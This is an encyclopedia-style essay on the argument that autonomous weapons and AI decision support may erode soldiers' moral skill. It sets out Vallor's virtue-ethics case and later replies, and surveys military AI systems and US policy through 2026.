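# Moral deskilling of soldiers through autonomous weapons

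## Virtue, deskilling and autonomous weapons

Moral deskilling is the loss of practical know-how in moral judgment and action, or the failure to acquire it, when the practice that builds it disappears. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that soldiers who hand decisions about lethal force to machines may lose this know-how, and that the loss would matter even if the machines made fewer mistakes than people.

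Her argument combines Aristotle's account of how people become good with a theory from the sociology of work about how factory workers lost their crafts. Judging it requires some knowledge of both, and of which weapons are at issue, since writers on the subject use the same words for quite different machines.

### Virtue and moral skill

In the Aristotelian tradition, a virtue is a settled character trait that a person acquires through practice and that leads them to act well reliably and for the right reasons. Honesty, courage and moderation are standard examples. *Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023), a critique of Vallor, adds from Aristotle that each virtue lies between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and foolhardiness, and that a virtue shapes what a person notices as well as what they do.

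People are not born with virtues, and which ones they develop depends largely on what they repeatedly do. In Vallor's example, a beginner learns honesty by following the example of someone who is already honest. With repetition, the learner starts to see without help what honesty requires, comes to value it for itself, and finds it easier. The practised person knows whom to tell the truth to, when, where, how, and how much of it to tell. A rule against lying would not provide this knowledge, because someone can follow it perfectly and still blurt out a friend's diagnosis in front of the friend's employer.

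Aristotle used the word *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom, for the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and judge well what to do about it. He held that the virtues give a person the right ends and that practical wisdom helps them find the means. Vallor treats practical wisdom as a kind of master virtue that coordinates the others.

Hovd retells a wartime case from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons. In 2004, Scharre's sniper team was watching Taliban infiltration routes on the Afghan–Pakistani border when villagers spotted it. A girl of about five or six then walked towards the soldiers with a couple of goats, as cover for scouting their position for Taliban fighters. Under the laws of war as Scharre understood them, she was a combatant and technically a lawful target, but nobody on the team suggested shooting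 her, even when they later went over what had gone wrong with the mission. The soldiers saw without discussion that they should not do what the law permitted, which is roughly what practical wisdom looks like in a soldier, although the story doesn't show where they had learned it.

Vallor uses a passage of the *Nicomachean Ethics* to separate virtue from skill. Aristotle says that to act virtuously, an agent must have knowledge, choose the act for its own sake, and act from "a firm and unchangeable character". Moral skill, which Vallor defines as practical know-how in moral judgment and action, covers only the first condition. An officer who is excellent at judging how much force a situation warrants, but takes the trouble only when a superior is watching, has moral skill but lacks virtue. Conversely, a soldier may sincerely and steadily want to do right but still do wrong by misreading the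 situation.

On this view, moral skill is therefore necessary for virtue but not sufficient. If automation destroyed soldiers' moral skill, they would lose their virtue too, whatever their intentions. Preserving the skill would not guarantee virtue, however, and an army with much practice in the use of force could still behave badly.

Hovd doubts that Aristotle supports the separation. The three conditions state what a virtuous act requires, but they do not imply that a virtuous person's mind contains a distinct layer of moral skills on which the virtues rest. Aristotle distinguished virtues from skills, though he held that people learn both by habituation. Hovd seems right about Aristotle, but acknowledges that this does little to weaken Vallor's argument. Vallor needs only the premise that the knowing part of virtue depends on practice, whether or not that part can exist by itself.

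### Deskilling

The other half of the idea, deskilling, comes from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman wrote as a Marxist and had worked as a coppersmith, pipefitter and steelworker before becoming a publisher. He wanted to explain why so many jobs seemed to require little thought in an economy that supposedly demanded ever more education.

Much of his answer concerns Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American founder of "scientific management". As a foreman, Taylor had noticed that the men under him knew far more about the work than he did, and that this knowledge let them set the pace. Machinists at the time were given a drawing and decided nearly everything else themselves. Taylor counted twelve variables in cutting metal on a lathe alone, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool, the depth of the cut and the speed of the machine. In 1880, at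 the Midvale Steel Company, he began experiments that lasted twenty-six years. After between 30,000 and 50,000 tests, he had reduced the results to a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step. His machinists then had to follow instructions derived from the tests instead of their own experience.

Braverman draws three principles from Taylor's writings:

1. Managers collect the knowledge that workers hold and reduce it to rules.
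2. They move the thinking out of the workshop and into a planning department. Braverman calls this the separation of conception from execution.
3. They use their monopoly of that knowledge to prescribe each task, including how to do it and how long it should take.

The workshop ends up, in his image, "like a hand, watched, corrected, and controlled by a distant brain".

Machinery then carried the process further. In numerical control, which was spreading through metalworking when Braverman wrote, a punched tape steers the machine tool. The tape contains the decisions a machinist used to make, so the operator needs only to know the equipment and carry out some simple routines. Braverman cites a survey of companies using the technique, one of which said that training a conventional machinist cost about twelve times as much as training an operator for the new system. He takes this to mean four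 months of training instead of four years.

The experienced machinist in this example may keep the craft for life, but the next operator never learns it. Skill can also decay in people who once had it. John Bellamy Foster's introduction to the 1998 edition quotes Adam Smith's older worry that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations has no occasion to exert his understanding and "naturally loses, therefore, the habit of such exertion". Moral deskilling could happen in either way, but failure to learn seems more serious for an army, which replaces its people every few years and trains newcomers on whatever equipment it then has.

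The comparison between factories and armies is imperfect because armed forces have more reasons to automate than Braverman's employers, who wanted control over their workers and cheaper labour. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, lists several: a falling tolerance for risk to their own personnel, competition with rival powers, enemy interference with communications, and combat too fast for people to follow. None of these involves a wish to take moral judgment away from soldiers. Any such loss would be a side effect, and commanders might be more willing to correct it than Taylor's managers were.

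Deskilling is also only one of technology's effects on work. Foster reports that later critics accused Braverman of overstating deskilling and neglecting reskilling, though Foster himself defends the book. Braverman had conceded that the growth of technical and administrative jobs complicated the picture for the working population as a whole. Vallor goes further and accepts that computers have raised skills about as often as they have lowered them, for instance by freeing office staff from filing and copying for more demanding work. Whether a given technology deskills anyone is, in her words, "an empirical question that depends upon the particular context of use". In a second paper, *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), she extends the point to morality, where she thinks technology could build up moral skills as well as erode them. Whether handing a task to a machine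 causes moral deskilling therefore depends on what moral judgment the task used to exercise and what the people who once did it now do instead.

### Kinds of weapon and kinds of supervision

Whether a weapon morally deskills soldiers depends heavily on the system. A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft. The soldier who flies it is away from the battlefield but still decides when it fires. The best-known example is the Predator, which the United States used for targeted strikes in the Middle East and Africa.

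A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action for people to approve. It does not have to involve a robot, since the people who approve a proposal may send a crewed aircraft or an infantry squad.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This definition follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, so a weapon can be autonomous even while a person is watching it (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

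Writers describe the person's role by where it sits in relation to a "loop" of decisions, from finding a target to attacking it. With a human in the loop, a person must decide on each attack. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. Some authors add a third category, out of the loop, for weapons that act without human supervision.

| System | Selection of the target | Decision to attack |
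|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | A person | A person, at a distance |
| Decision-support system | Software proposes, a person approves | A person |
| Autonomous weapon, human on the loop | The weapon | The weapon, unless a person stops it |
| Autonomous weapon, human out of the loop | The weapon | The weapon |

Sources use "semi-autonomous" and "on the loop" inconsistently enough to cause confusion. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) classes the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons as having a human in the loop. These weapons attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, applies "semi-autonomous" to systems with a human on the loop. Vallor uses "on the loop" both for a supervisor with a veto and for one who must approve or reject every request to attack,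 though the table classes the second as in the loop.

Much of the later disagreement about moral deskilling depends on such differences. A drone pilot still judges whether to fire, so any damage to that pilot's moral skill would have to come from distance or routine. Someone who approves a computer's proposals also judges, but the software has already framed the case. A supervisor on the loop may go a whole shift without judging anything, and may have no time to judge when a decision is needed. *Warfare* gives the examples of the US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, defensive systems that permit human control but work so fast that a person can hardly monitor them or react.

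The same drone could give its operator regular practice in deciding whether to attack, or almost none, depending on how an armed force chooses to use it. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones, which can find and track targets by themselves, as having an operator on the loop. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, which Just Security cites, an operator must still make the final decision on each attack.

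A person's approval does not always cover the attack that follows. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether attacking them one by one still counts as attacking the group the commander selected. The commander exercised judgment, but the situation changed before the drones arrived.

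### Systems in use in late 2026

In most current combat drones, the operator still finds the target and decides whether to attack, according to *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026), which relayed a *New Scientist* article in June 2026. This is true even in Ukraine, where machines increasingly hold the front line, as *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in February.

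With many drones, a person chooses the target and the drone has some autonomy in reaching it. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio link.

Israel's Harpy has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters on its own since the early 1990s, but a weapon that homes in on radars replaces far less moral judgment than one that picks out people. Reports of weapons that pick out people are harder to confirm. A 2021 UN report described possible autonomous attacks by Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya, but the manufacturer disputes that the drones acted autonomously. A Ukrainian developer told *New Scientist* of a trial about two years earlier in which drones searched an area and attacked without any link to an operator. The developers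 say there were dead Russian soldiers and wrecked vehicles in the area afterwards. Ukraine has not adopted the method widely.

Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025, can select and attack targets on its own. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), drawing on the *New York Times*, reports that the Ukrainian military says the same of a drone whose wreckage killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that investigators found an Nvidia computing module and readable object-recognition software in the wreckage. Both accounts rest on the findings of one party to the war. A drone with such software may still attack a target chosen by a human, so the find does not by itself prove that the drone chose its own target.

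As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that US forces had deployed offensive weapons that select targets without human involvement, although the Pentagon has not explicitly denied doing so. AI decision support has advanced further. In the war in Iran, AI has automated or advised on steps before and after the aiming and firing of weapons.

American policy now favours faster adoption of military AI. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The command was still being set up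 on 2 December, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the next steps.

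## Vallor's argument that automation removes moral practice

Vallor wrote *The Future of Military Virtue* for a 2013 conference on cyber conflict, when most critics of autonomous weapons were asking whether machines could obey the laws of war. She asked instead what would happen to the soldiers. For the sake of argument, she granted the most optimistic forecasts of roboticists such as Ronald Arkin, who thought that machines without anger, fear or vengefulness could make fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers.

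### The argument in steps

Vallor does not number her premises, but in order they are roughly these:

1. Military virtue restrains violence and keeps soldiers within the moral community, so losing it would be a serious harm.
2. A soldier cannot have military virtue without moral skill in the use of force.
3. People acquire that skill only by repeatedly making decisions about force.
4. Automation moves many of these decisions from soldiers to machines, and the supervisory work left over exercises a much narrower set of skills.
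5. Soldiers will have nowhere else to learn the skill unless armed forces deliberately preserve or create opportunities for practice.

Vallor concludes that unless armed forces take such steps, automation may morally deskill soldiers and endanger military virtue, even if the machines make fewer mistakes than people.

Vallor claims only that automation may deskill soldiers, and only if nobody acts to prevent it. This makes the argument modest but hard to test. An army that automated heavily and kept its soldiers' judgment intact would count against her only if it had made no special effort to preserve that judgment. She also accepts that armies can deskill soldiers without machines, by giving them decision trees and legal templates to follow in place of moral reasoning, so automation would make an existing weakness worse.

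Vallor's argument depends heavily on the premise that military virtue is worth having, though she does not think war itself is virtuous. She claims that a society which expects its soldiers to fight with courage, honour and compassion keeps them inside the moral community while they do things that would otherwise put them outside it. She compares this expectation to a contract that benefits both sides. This gives soldiers a reason to spare civilians and to show some restraint towards enemies whom they recognise as fellow professionals, and it separates soldiers from criminals and mercenaries. It also helps them live with acts that are brutal in themselves, and lets civilians welcome them home. Vallor contrasts the parades for American veterans of the Second World War with the indifference and hostility that often met those who returned from Vietnam.

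Vallor sees a further benefit after the war. Augustine urged soldiers to remain benevolent in battle so that some moral bond would survive until peace became possible. Where armed forces abandoned this ideal, as in Cambodia, Rwanda and Srebrenica, Vallor finds a shallow peace, with distrust and fear that last for generations. These cases support the claim that restraint matters, but automation played no part in them, so they do not show that a loss of moral practice leads to such crimes. In a companion chapter, *Armed Robots and Military Virtue* (2014), Vallor holds that the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force, restrain soldiers partly because people expect soldiers to have virtuous motives.

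If machines made fewer mistakes, civilians would be safer, so some of these benefits might survive without virtuous soldiers. Vallor also has a reason for regretting the loss that does not depend on outcomes. People mourn the decline of handicrafts even when factory goods are just as good, because they value the connection between an object and its skilled maker. She thinks it would be sad if people could no longer make beautiful and useful things, even if machines supplied them all, and she considers moral skill far more valuable than craft skill.

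Unlike carpentry, though, judging when to kill is a skill most people would be glad never to need. Vallor answers that automation would not remove the need for it, because people would still start wars, oversee them and suffer in them. The comparison with carpentry also doesn't show how much the skill is worth relative to human lives, since nobody dies because a carpenter makes a table by hand. Vallor accepts that any moral assessment of autonomous weapons would have to take a reduction in civilian deaths into account, and insists only that other things matter too.

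### Why a human supervisor does not solve the problem

Vallor doubts that a person kept on the loop, with the power to stop the machine, would have time to use it. She cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on weapons already in service that gave the operator a fraction of a second for a veto. In air combat, the delay of a satellite link alone can be too long. One person may also have to watch dozens or hundreds of machines, as an American research programme on robot swarms envisaged. Vallor writes that such supervisors might have less discretion than air traffic controllers. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output over one's own judgment or other evidence, makes a veto even less likely.

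Suppose one supervisor oversees 50 drones, and each drone sends a request to attack every ten minutes. That makes 300 requests an hour, or one every 12 seconds. If properly checking the camera picture, the map and the people nearby took two minutes, the supervisor could check 30 requests an hour and would have to decide the other 270 with almost no checking. In a real battle, the requests would also bunch together.

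Vallor's deeper objection would apply even if an army added staff so that ten supervisors, with five drones each, had the full two minutes per request. She argues that a supervisor deserves the authority to override a decision only if they are an expert in decisions of the same or a similar kind. On most theories of expertise, becoming an expert takes repeated practice, with the chance to learn from mistakes and successes and to be corrected by existing experts. Once machines make the decisions, nobody gets this practice. The machines cannot serve as models either, because they work too fast and too differently from people. The first supervisors might be veterans who had made such decisions themselves, but their successors would have experience only of supervising.

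This is the strongest part of the paper, because Vallor makes the human safeguard depend on the practice that automation removes. However, the argument depends heavily on how close a "similar" decision has to be. An officer who has run checkpoints or called in artillery has had to weigh force against the risk to bystanders, and some of that judgment might carry over to requests from drones. Vallor does not say how much. She expects supervision to teach little, but supervisors who regularly learned which of their approvals had been mistakes would get some of the feedback that she thinks expertise requires.

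### Target lists and cyber defence

Vallor's argument also applies to software that guides human soldiers. Vallor discusses an algorithm from West Point's Network Science Center that ranks the members of a terrorist network by their value as targets. It tended to rank mid-level lieutenants above senior commanders, and its developers suggested that its choices might be better than human analysts' choices. A special forces team could act on the ranking as easily as a drone could. Vallor then imagines armies relying on such software to decide whether to kill or capture a target, when, and with which weapon. The officers involved might need no moral skill, only the technical competence to pass the computer's decisions accurately down the chain of command.

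Her other case is a program that defends government networks by counter-attacking whatever system an intrusion seems to come from. Again she assumes that it works well and responds in proportion. A human supervisor must approve each counter-attack, but works in an organisation where people no longer make such decisions, and so has had nowhere to learn how to make them. Vallor sets out the supervisor argument in full here rather than in her discussion of drones. The argument suits cyber conflict because supervisors there probably have less earlier experience to draw on than an infantry officer does.

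### Snap judgments and the American directive

Vallor argues that quick judgment is what moral expertise looks like. A person with practical wisdom sees the right course without laborious calculation because of earlier practice. This answers a possible objection that machines would take away little real moral reflection, since soldiers already make life-and-death decisions in moments and with poor information. Rules of engagement also need someone who can apply them well. Not every officer has this ability, but catastrophe becomes much more likely if nobody in the chain of command has it.

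The reply is convincing, but it weakens her complaint about time. If an expert can judge well in an instant, 12 seconds may be enough for one who can see the scene clearly. The short deadline is a problem when supervisors lack practice or information.

Vallor also addressed the Pentagon's November 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. *Wired* had reported in a headline that a human would always decide when a robot kills. Vallor pointed out that the directive bound only American forces and would expire in ten years, before most scholars expected reliable autonomous weapons to exist. The directive also did not change the fact that even semi-autonomous weapons were leaving people too little time to decide.

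The directive's expiry mattered less than Vallor feared. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, explained in a briefing covered by Breaking Defense that the Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. It updated this one in January 2023, with changes he called "relatively minor". Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the new version inadequate but agreed that it did not radically change the policy.

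But the protection was weaker than the headline suggested. The 2023 directive requires the Department of Defense to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), and Horowitz confirmed that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that protect bases, ships and vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles.

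The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons, so it leaves out Vallor's counter-attack program and probably the target-ranking software. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would close part of this gap. The directive requires training for each system, but teaching people to operate a weapon is different from giving them practice in deciding when force is justified.

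The policy may already have changed again. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for an update, which passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The memorandum also requires an annual review. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require that operators can supervise and stop a system, and that the system records how it selected targets. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. If supervisors got to study this material, it could help with the problem Vallor identified by showing them where their judgment had gone wrong.

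### Vallor's remedies

Vallor thinks that giving up automated warfare might be ideal, but doubts that armies would abandon something so useful. The engineers who program the machines could instead cultivate moral skill, but she objects that they would need practice too, and that reading about just war does not supply it. War games and virtual reality might give engineers and supervisors a way to practise, but she finds it "highly questionable" that simulations could have the richness and moral gravity to produce genuine virtue.

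Vallor's doubt about simulators is probably too strong, given her own distinction between skill and virtue. A simulated strike may not teach anyone to care about the people in a building, but it might teach a supervisor to notice signs that they are civilians, which is part of moral skill. Vallor does not investigate the empirical question of whether this lesson carries over to real operations.

Vallor prefers to limit automation to situations in which people consistently make grave and intolerable errors, and to leave soldiers plenty of decisions elsewhere. Defence against incoming missiles seems a good candidate for automation, since people react too slowly and the system replaces little moral judgment. This policy would directly answer the supervisor argument, because the army would keep producing people who had made such decisions themselves.

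Vallor's rule would also leave the decision with people when they do somewhat worse than machines, but not gravely worse, and she does not work out the consequences. If Arkin's forecasts came true, some civilians would die so that soldiers could stay in practice. Vallor could answer that skilled soldiers prevent other deaths, for example when machines fail. But then the case for keeping the skill would depend on outcomes again, and the comparison with crafts would add little to it.

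Alongside this limit, Vallor suggests AI that informs soldiers' judgment instead of replacing it. Software could point out morally important features of a battlefield, or show soldiers how well their habits and decisions match the standards of honour and restraint they are supposed to hold. Feedback on past decisions is promising because it would provide some of the correction that expertise depends on, at a time when soldiers can think. Advice before a decision is riskier, because a program that highlights what matters in a scene does some of the noticing that practical wisdom requires, and automation bias may keep the soldier from looking further.

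### Later versions of the argument

By 2015 Vallor was applying the idea to new media and social robots as well as weapons. She thought neither the market nor the wider culture was pushing technology towards improving moral skills, so someone might have to intervene. This fits her 2013 argument, in which deskilling is a danger people can still avert.

Vallor argues that soldiers lose moral skill because machines take over their decisions. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *Silicon Valley Goes to War* (2021), argues that they can lose it while still making decisions, because working inside digital systems changes how they reason. She takes from the philosopher Günther Anders the idea that people feel inferior to the machines they build and begin to measure themselves by machine standards. Speed and optimisation then become standards for moral thinking too. Soldiers come to treat ethical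 questions as technical problems with a best answer, and lose the habit of facing dilemmas that have no best answer.

One of her examples is the "ethical governor", a software module that Arkin and Patrick Ulam designed for armed robots. It checks a possible attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, then shows the operator whether firing is permitted. Two operators together can override it. Schwarz objects that the module could not warn them if it had mistaken a fighter who was laying down arms for a lawful target, or if someone had set the acceptable level of civilian harm too high. The operators know little about the scene beyond what they see on the screen, so they would struggle to notice either mistake.

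Schwarz's evidence is indirect. She draws on research into automation bias and on studies of smartphone and video-game interfaces, and acknowledges that military interfaces have been studied too little. Her account also seems to conflict with Vallor's, since Schwarz treats moral reasoning as slow and opposed to speed, while Vallor thinks a virtuous soldier can see at once what to do. The two views are compatible if the slow reasoning happens while the soldier is learning. Schwarz borrows the phrase "ethical muscle memory" from the military ethicist David Whetham, who uses it to describe how engaging with a situation in advance makes it easier to act rightly when it arises. She argues that this memory withers when technology takes over morally relevant decisions. Whetham's idea also gives some support to rehearsal, and so to the simulators that Vallor doubted.

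Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, have since applied the argument to decision-support systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, an article in the *InterAgency Journal*. They favour the use of AI and think that officers who routinely ignored helpful tools would lack prudence, but they worry about the habits officers form. If people become just by doing just acts, as Aristotle held, then officers who keep deferring to software are also forming their characters, even when the software gives better answers than they would have found. Ringquist and Thompson connect this with *akrasia*, Aristotle's term for weakness of will, because an officer under pressure is tempted to take the quick, technically correct answer instead of thinking the problem through.

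Ringquist and Thompson illustrate the pace of such decisions with Israel's use of AI in Gaza. They report that by late 2023, officers were treating the software's results as recommendations for lethal strikes within twenty seconds or less, not much longer than the supervisor of 50 drones would have. They explicitly decline to judge whether the leaders involved lost any moral skill, so the case illustrates the conditions that worried Vallor but provides no evidence that those conditions erode moral skill.

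Their remedies are more concrete than hers. They recommend that officers learn the army's planning processes both with and without AI, and that training with AI include training against relying on it too much. They add that the AI will sometimes be unavailable and the staff will still have to make a plan, a practical reason that might persuade commanders who aren't interested in Aristotle's ethics. An army that followed this advice would preserve some practice in deliberation, but much of it would probably take place in classrooms and exercises, where Vallor doubted that people could acquire genuine virtue.

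## Replies that soldiers keep their moral skill or gain a different one

Vallor assumes that new weapons take moral decisions away from soldiers. Some writers reply that soldiers who fight from a distance still make many moral decisions, and may make them better than soldiers in combat. Most of these replies concern remotely piloted drones, so they may not hold for weapons that choose their own targets.

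### Drone pilots and prudence

Biggar (2023), in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, replies directly to Vallor that drone pilots are "differently skilled, not de-skilled". Biggar, a theologian at Oxford, accepts that pilots far from the battlefield will not develop physical courage as infantry soldiers must. But he argues that they grow in prudence, or practical wisdom, because pain, fear and anger are less likely to distort their judgment and because they gain experience in deciding when to strike.

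He adds that armies have never expected the same virtues of everyone, since some people who wage war have always been safer than others. Distance may even make drone pilots more restrained. The psychologist Dave Grossman argued that soldiers are more reluctant to kill the closer they are to the enemy, and a drone's camera can show its pilot the target's face. A pilot might then share some of the infantry soldier's reluctance to kill while having far more time and safety to act on it.

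But people can gain a different skill and still become less skilled. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026), Güneysu objects that deskilling includes learning a new but lesser skill on the job. Braverman's operators of tape-controlled machine tools are an example.

This shows that Biggar's slogan doesn't settle the matter, but it doesn't refute his argument that pilots become better at practical judgment itself, the ability Vallor fears soldiers will lose. Güneysu mentions American drone strikes that hit weddings and other peaceful gatherings, but neither he nor Biggar compares the judgment of drone crews with that of other soldiers. Pilots may also lack the feedback that expertise requires, since they may see an explosion and never learn who died in it.

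A drone pilot who has learned to judge well in safety has not learned to judge well while afraid. Biggar partly recognises this limit when he warns against training a person in one set of virtues and then giving them a role that requires another. An army that followed this advice could not freely move its drone pilots into ground units or expect them to lead infantry later in their careers.

Biggar's case depends on the pilot being calm and making the decisions. A supervisor may be just as calm, and one who must approve each attack also decides every time, so Biggar's reply could apply to them if they had enough time and feedback. It applies much less well to a supervisor who can only veto attacks, because they may rarely decide anything. A conscientious one could still get some practice by asking, at every attack, whether they would have ordered it, but the job would run just as smoothly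 if they didn't.

Research on people who supervise groups of drones gives some reason to doubt that watching is a good substitute for deciding. Longo (2026) reviews this work in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, mainly with disaster response in mind, and reports that researchers have linked passive monitoring and restricted intervention with poorer awareness of the situation, a weaker sense of control and less readiness to step in. These findings concern attention and confidence, and moral judgment could in principle survive a decline in both, though it's hard to judge a situation well without following it.

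Longo also describes systems that estimate an operator's mental state from signals such as brain activity, heart rate and eye movements, and give the drones more autonomy when the operator is overloaded. He worries that this may take away the difficult cases through which people develop practical judgment. If the hardest moral decisions are also the ones that overload people, the operator would be left with the easy ones.

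Biggar treats weapons that decide for themselves as a separate question and is much more cautious about them. He thinks a decision to strike requires a judgment of proportionality, or whether the military aim justifies the expected deaths, and that no fixed number programmed into a weapon could replace this judgment. He also thinks a grave enough threat might justify launching a fully autonomous weapon, but the people responsible would have to face the worst that could happen and resist both wishful thinking and automation bias. His position therefore requires prudent commanders, and he does not explain how they would become prudent if machines had been making the individual decisions throughout their careers.

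His discussion of Israel's Harpy drone suggests a possible answer, because a person still chooses the kind of target it attacks. Choosing when, where and against what to launch such a weapon is a serious moral decision, and officers who made it often might become good at it. Alexander quotes a similar hope from Christian Brose's book *The Kill Chain* that machines could take over technical tasks and leave more people free to concentrate on the ethics of war.

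This seems the best way to extend "differently skilled" to autonomous weapons, but fewer people would make such decisions, and each decision would cover many attacks that nobody considers one by one. The officer would have to foresee situations the weapon might encounter, such as a family sheltering beside a radar, perhaps without ever having faced such a situation. Vallor's supervisor argument would then apply to the officer who launches the weapon as well as to the person who watches it.

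### Distance and the martial virtues

Scholars separately debate how distance affects virtues other than practical wisdom. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2013 that the traditional martial virtues have little place in the work of remote drone pilots. In his view, they need no courage because they face no danger, and they cannot show loyalty because they take no risks for their comrades. Killing people who cannot shoot back also seemed dishonourable to him, though he found this intuition hard to explain. He doubted, too, that a video screen conveys enough of a person's humanity for genuine mercy.

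Marcus Schulzke proposed that drone pilots should rely mainly on rules. Rules make conduct more uniform and easier to check, and pilots who are out of danger have time to interpret them. Neil Renic described a related historical change in which the warrior ideal came to depend less on accepting danger and more on professional restraint and obedience to the laws of war.

Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, think these arguments exaggerate the change. Soldiers have often feared disgrace, or letting their comrades down, more than death, and a drone pilot can feel these fears too. Loyalty can extend to a regiment or a country as well as to the person in the next trench. Soldiers may also lawfully fire on fleeing enemies who cannot shoot back at that moment, so if attacking enemies who cannot shoot back were dishonourable, much of ordinary warfare would be too.

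They also doubt that rules would be much easier to follow than virtues. Good people and good rules both give quick answers in easy cases, but in hard cases someone has to interpret the rule, which requires practical wisdom. If a rule gave a very clear answer where a person of good character was deeply unsure, that would be a reason to suspect the rule. They conclude that soldiers need practical wisdom whichever moral theory they accept, and point out that even a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can want armies to teach it. This helps Vallor, because her worry about lost practice then does not depend on accepting Aristotle's ethics.

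Rebera and Wood argue that distance mainly gives soldiers more time, less stress and fewer distractions when they face a moral decision. Others can therefore expect more of them and excuse fewer mistakes. This raises a difficulty for Vallor, who emphasised that experts often see at once what to do. Rebera and Wood reply, in effect, that experts can do this only in easy cases, and that even virtuous people need to think carefully about dilemmas. If so, an unhurried drone pilot may get better practice with hard cases than an infantry soldier who has to react immediately.

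Rebera and Wood do not argue against Vallor by name, and they cite her 2016 book *Technology and the Virtues* with approval for its idea that people need a special practical wisdom to live well with new technologies. They also warn of a "serious risk of automation bias". Soldiers may trust data from algorithms too much and the word of their comrades too little, especially junior comrades. They want soldiers to learn the limits of their tools and to question a system's assessment of whether an attack is proportionate.

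They include autonomous weapons among the technologies they discuss, but their argument is about soldiers no longer facing risk, while Vallor's is about soldiers no longer making decisions. A pilot who is out of danger may have more time to think, but a supervisor with 50 drones and 12 seconds per request does not, even in a safe control room.

### The surrender of Ruslan Anitin

Rebera and Wood's main evidence for mercy at a distance is the surrender of Ruslan Anitin, a Russian conscript, in May 2023. Drones from Ukraine's 92nd Mechanized Brigade were following him through the trenches at Bakhmut when he threw away his gun and raised his hands. McCluskey, Dean and Voitovych report in *Ukrainians were ‘ready to eliminate’ Russian soldier before dramatic surrender, commander says* (2023) that a drone carrying explosives was ready to kill him.

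The Ukrainians spared Anitin. The pilot dropped a note telling him to follow the drone if he wanted to surrender, and he followed it to Ukrainian positions, dodging a mortar round on the way. The pilot later told the *Wall Street Journal* that, although Anitin was an enemy, "I still felt sorry for him".

If the pilot described his feelings truthfully, his case shows that a person can feel compassion for an enemy seen only through a drone's camera, and that Sparrow's doubt about mercy was too strong. But a single case doesn't show how often this happens, and armies have more reason to publicise a surrender they accepted than one they ignored. McCluskey and colleagues note that the published video was edited and set to music, and that they had not seen the raw footage.

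It is also unclear how much the pilot's character affected the outcome. He reportedly said that he decided to spare Anitin after watching him plead, but Rebera and Wood write that officers conferred and gave the order to take him prisoner. Ukraine's army had already planned for surrenders to drones. *How to Surrender to a Drone* (Schneier 2022) described a Ukrainian video with instructions for Russian soldiers to make eye contact with the drone, raise their arms and follow it. The law also forbids soldiers to kill an enemy who has clearly surrendered. Sparrow defines mercy as holding back, out of compassion, from harm that would have been justified, so accepting a surrender may be closer to obeying a rule than to showing mercy.

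In a later case, on 17 June 2025, a pilot of Ukraine's 414th Brigade was flying an attack drone towards a Russian soldier when the man raised his hands. Instead of attacking, the pilot escorted him to Ukrainian positions. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops capture Russian soldier using FPV drone* (2025) quotes the brigade as saying that the pilot had acted in line with humanitarian law. It was the first time the unit had taken a prisoner in this way. The case makes Anitin's surrender a little harder to dismiss as a freak event, but the account comes from the brigade itself.

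As Rebera and Wood acknowledge, many Ukrainian drone pilots work close to the front and are in almost constant danger of death, so they are also a poor guide to how safe pilots behave. Their mercy may come partly from this shared danger, which remote pilots do not face.

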